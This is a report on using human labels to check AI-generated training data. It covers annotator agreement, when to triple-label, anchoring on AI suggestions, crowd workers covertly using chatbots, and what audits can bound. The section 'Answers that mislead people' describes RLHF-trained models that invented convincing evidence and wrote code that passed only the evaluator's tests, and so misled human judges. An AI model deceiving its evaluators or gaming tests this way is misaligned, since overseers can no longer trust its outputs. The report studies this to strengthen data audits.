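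Many of these disagreements are probably legitimate, because one person may want a short answer and another a thorough one. Treating them all as mistakes can erase real preferences. RLTHF may have treated them this way when it reversed a quarter of one dataset's labels. A developer can keep the disagreement in the training data by using a fraction as the label, such as 0.7 if seven people in ten prefer the first answer.

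People agree more often on safety labels when they have a written policy. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people used a written policy to label 850 chatbot answers to ordinary requests and attacks, divided into nine sets. They were unanimous on an average of 87.7% of the answers in a set, but on only 64% in the hardest set. Average agreement corrected for chance was 0.786 out of 1. This measure can rank sets differently from the share of unanimous labels. On one set of attacks, the three were unanimous 92% of the time but had a chance-corrected score of only 0.527, while on another they were unanimous 80% of the time and scored 0.725. Almost all the answers in the first set probably belonged to one class, so people would often have agreed by chance.

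In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people checked each sampled item against a safety rule, in 13 language settings. Their individual judgements matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% on answers written to be borderline between safe and unsafe. A language model had produced the dataset's labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, could change if different people relabelled it. The estimate is an extrapolation from AI labellers, pairs of which gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples. Earlier studies had found that people disagree more than AI labellers do.

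Discussion can reduce disagreement. For *EditScore* (2025), pairs of experts discussed their rankings of edited images, and a single pair's rankings matched the majority view of the full group more than 97% of the time. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, especially when one person may have deferred to the other during discussion. Liu and colleagues found that AI labellers guided by human examples matched their verified human labels more often than people working alone did. The people who first made those verified labels had been allowed to consult language models, so some of the AI's matches may be shared mistakes.

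### When to label the same item three times

If each person labels a yes/no item correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three people is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.8, this is 89.6%.

Suppose the AI label has a chance w of being wrong. Replacing it with one person's label removes w − (1 − p) errors on average. Three human labels spread over three such items therefore remove

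3(w + p − 1),

while three labels on one item remove

w + 3p² − 2p³ − 1.

If the AI is wrong on 40% of hard cases and people are right on 80%, using three human labels on three different items removes 0.6 errors on average, while using all three on one item removes about 0.3. But if the AI is wrong on only 22%, labelling three items removes 0.06 errors and labelling one item three times removes 0.12. The table shows when three labels on one item are the better choice.

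| One person's accuracy | Accuracy of a majority of three | AI error rates at which three labels on one item are better |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 35% to 42% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 22% to 34% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 10% to 25% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 3% to 14% |

Above each range, the developer should spread the labels across more items. Below it, the developer should keep the AI label, because even a majority of three human labels is less accurate. Repeated labels therefore help mainly on items where people and the AI are about equally likely to be wrong. They don't help if everyone misreads the item in the same way.

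A developer can decide how many labels each item needs as the labels come in. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a rule that collects one label for every item and then repeatedly adds a label to the item whose label is least certain. For training data, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found in *Quantity vs Quality* that relabelling old examples became more important, relative to adding new ones, as the error rate rose. They tested this by adding label errors to a set of handwritten digits.

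For measuring an average, such as a chatbot's pass rate, spreading is better. If a budget of B labels puts m labels on each item, the variance of the average is

(m × variation between items + variation between labels of one item) / B,

which grows with m. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, proved a related result for deciding which of two classifiers is more accurate. One label on each of many items beats majority votes on fewer. Human mistakes make both classifiers look worse, but they needn't change the order. If people are wrong at random 5% of the time, true accuracies of 90% and 92% become 86% and 87.8%.

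Experiments also favour spreading a fixed labelling budget over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per item than with two ratings on half as many items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few labels predict a whole panel's votes. Spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15 comparisons, and significantly better in 14. Extra votes on the same item still helped, but on three emotion datasets the second vote reduced prediction error only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

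A quality floor requires more than one person to label some of the items, because random human mistakes shift the AI's estimated error rate, and labelling more items doesn't correct this. If two people label the same 200 items and disagree on 19, each is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming they are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. The 95% interval for that human error rate is about 3% to 7%. In the earlier example, that range put the AI's error rate between 2.9% and 6.9%.

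Independence is a strong assumption for human labellers, as it was for AI labellers. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes it by allowing labellers to share a source of error if the researcher has recorded that source and accounts for it, but a shared source that nobody has recorded is still a problem.

### Labelling after seeing an AI's answer

Showing people the AI's label to save time can change their answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers, who assigned themes to excerpts from conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about vaccines and the pandemic in New York. Some worked without AI suggestions, and others were shown themes suggested by GPT-4. These suggestions were listed below the excerpt for some workers, with or without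 a note that they came from AI, and already highlighted on the answer form for others.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

People who saw the suggestions took longer, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people who didn't see suggestions, so they hadn't just stopped reading.

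Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 answers against different human labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority label from people who worked without its suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions in a list. People who saw suggestions also described the conversations differently, using the theme "basing decisions on data" 19 times, compared with 4 times without suggestions.

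Some of the added themes may have been correct, since people working alone could easily overlook one of the 20 options. The experiment had no expert answers to compare against, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 helped people find correct themes or they deferred to it. Either way, an anchor set made like this can't provide an independent measure of GPT-4's error rate.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgements with expert answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in four of the seven figures that counted towards the results. People judged only 66% to 68% of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required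 an understanding of the labelling rules.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Reviewers rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right one for each rejection, though their accuracy didn't clearly change. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the low score on rule-based errors may reflect a lack of knowledge more than trust in the AI.

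Experts also defer to AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people working in pathology shifted their estimates towards an AI's, especially under time pressure. They shifted further than people in earlier research on advice from algorithms, who moved an average of about 45% of the way towards the advice. At that rate, someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on 29%. More experienced people relied on the AI less, which may have led them to ignore some good advice.

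### Keeping human labels independent

The simplest protection is to hide the AI's label. Labelling should be blind for an audit sample or an anchor set, since Schroeder and colleagues found that showing the AI's label saved no time. If reviewers also need to see the AI's answer, the developer can record the reviewers' own answers first and use only those for measurement.

A developer with an existing review process can measure how much reviewers defer to the AI by hiding its label on a random half of the items. If reviewers agree with the AI on 95% of 200 items when they see its label and on 80% of another 200 when they don't, the 15-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. At $2.50 per label, the test costs $1,000.

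Another option is to have people choose between two conflicting AI answers, as in *Double Triangle Annotation*, a project to transcribe nineteenth-century French medical directories. Two models read each entry, and a person saw only the fields where the models differed. A second pair of models and another person did the same, and a final reviewer settled the remaining conflicts. On a test page, 0.3% of the words in the final text were wrong.

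The paper argues that people defer less to the models when they see conflicting answers, but it didn't compare this with showing them a single suggestion or having them label blind. In one of its errors, both models in one pair misread the name "Taibout" as "Taitbout", and because they agreed, nobody checked it. The other pair disagreed, reading "Taitbout" and "Taihout", and the person chose "Taitbout", so both teams ended up with the same wrong name. A random check of 60 fields on which the models had agreed found no errors, which rules out only error rates above about 5%.

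### Labellers who use AI themselves

Hiding the AI's label doesn't help if the labeller asks a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise texts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

More recent evidence suggests that the practice is still common. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions. In their own survey of researchers, which closed in March 2026, 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI use. The true number affected is probably higher, because there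 is no reliable way to detect it. (Nine of the 155 researchers who completed the survey said they had used AI to answer parts of it.)

All these figures concern written answers. People may copy less when a label takes one click, because copying saves them less effort. But the copying would be harder to notice, since a click has no writing style.

Even moderate copying can invalidate a quality floor. Suppose 10% of the AI labels are wrong, and 30% of the human labels are copied from a model that makes the same mistakes. If the other human labels are all correct, an audit of 500 items will find about 35 mismatches, or 7%. The 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 9%, below the true rate of 10%.

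Researchers' most common precautions against AI use are warnings and attention checks. Some disable copying and pasting, which makes using AI less convenient but doesn't prevent it. A developer collecting labels can mix in 20 items that people can judge easily but the AI is known to get wrong. A labeller who repeats most of the AI's mistakes on these items is probably copying its answers.

### Answers that mislead people

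Some wrong answers convince even people who work alone and try hard. Training on human approval can make this worse, because it rewards answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They trained small models to score well on a stand-in for human judgement. For questions, the stand-in was a reward model trained either on human judgements of answers to the same kind of question or on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For programs, it was whether the code passed two simple tests, because people checking code tended to write only two or three.

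People then judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns cover only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Human judgements wrong, before | After | Wrong answers that people approved, before | After |
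|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. People spent about as long on each answer after training as before, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of apparent quality, the model misled people much less often.

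The models had about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date. The three-minute limit also mattered, because the passages averaged 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. People without a time limit gave the reference answers, so the questions were answerable. Twenty minutes of a generalist's time would cost about $17, compared with $2.50 for three minutes. Nobody tested how much the extra time would have helped.

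### What remains of the floor when people can't judge

An audit can still support a quality floor when reviewers miss some wrong labels, but the floor is lower. In the earlier example, an audit that found no errors in 300 labels showed that at most about 1% were wrong, assuming reviewers catch every error. If they approve 65% of wrong labels, as reviewers did with wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' first test, they catch only 35%, and the limit rises to 1% / 0.35, or about 2.9%. The developer has to measure the catch rate on similar items with known answers. As the catch rate approaches zero, the limit rises to 100% and the audit no longer supports any floor.

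Reviewers can also mark items they can't judge. Suppose these make up 10% of a dataset, and an audit shows that at most 3% of the rest are wrong. If all the unjudged labels were wrong, up to 0.9 × 3% + 10% = 12.7% of the whole dataset would be wrong, and the developer can't claim a lower limit than that. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses the same worst-case reasoning for answers that nobody has checked. This reasoning is safe only if people recognise what they can't judge, but on Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, reviewers more often approved wrong answers with complete confidence after the model's training.

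Without a measured catch rate or an outside check, such as a program's full test suite, the audit still gives an upper bound on how often the AI labels differ from those of particular reviewers under particular instructions and a set time. A developer can honestly report this as a bound on disagreement, but not on the share of wrong labels.
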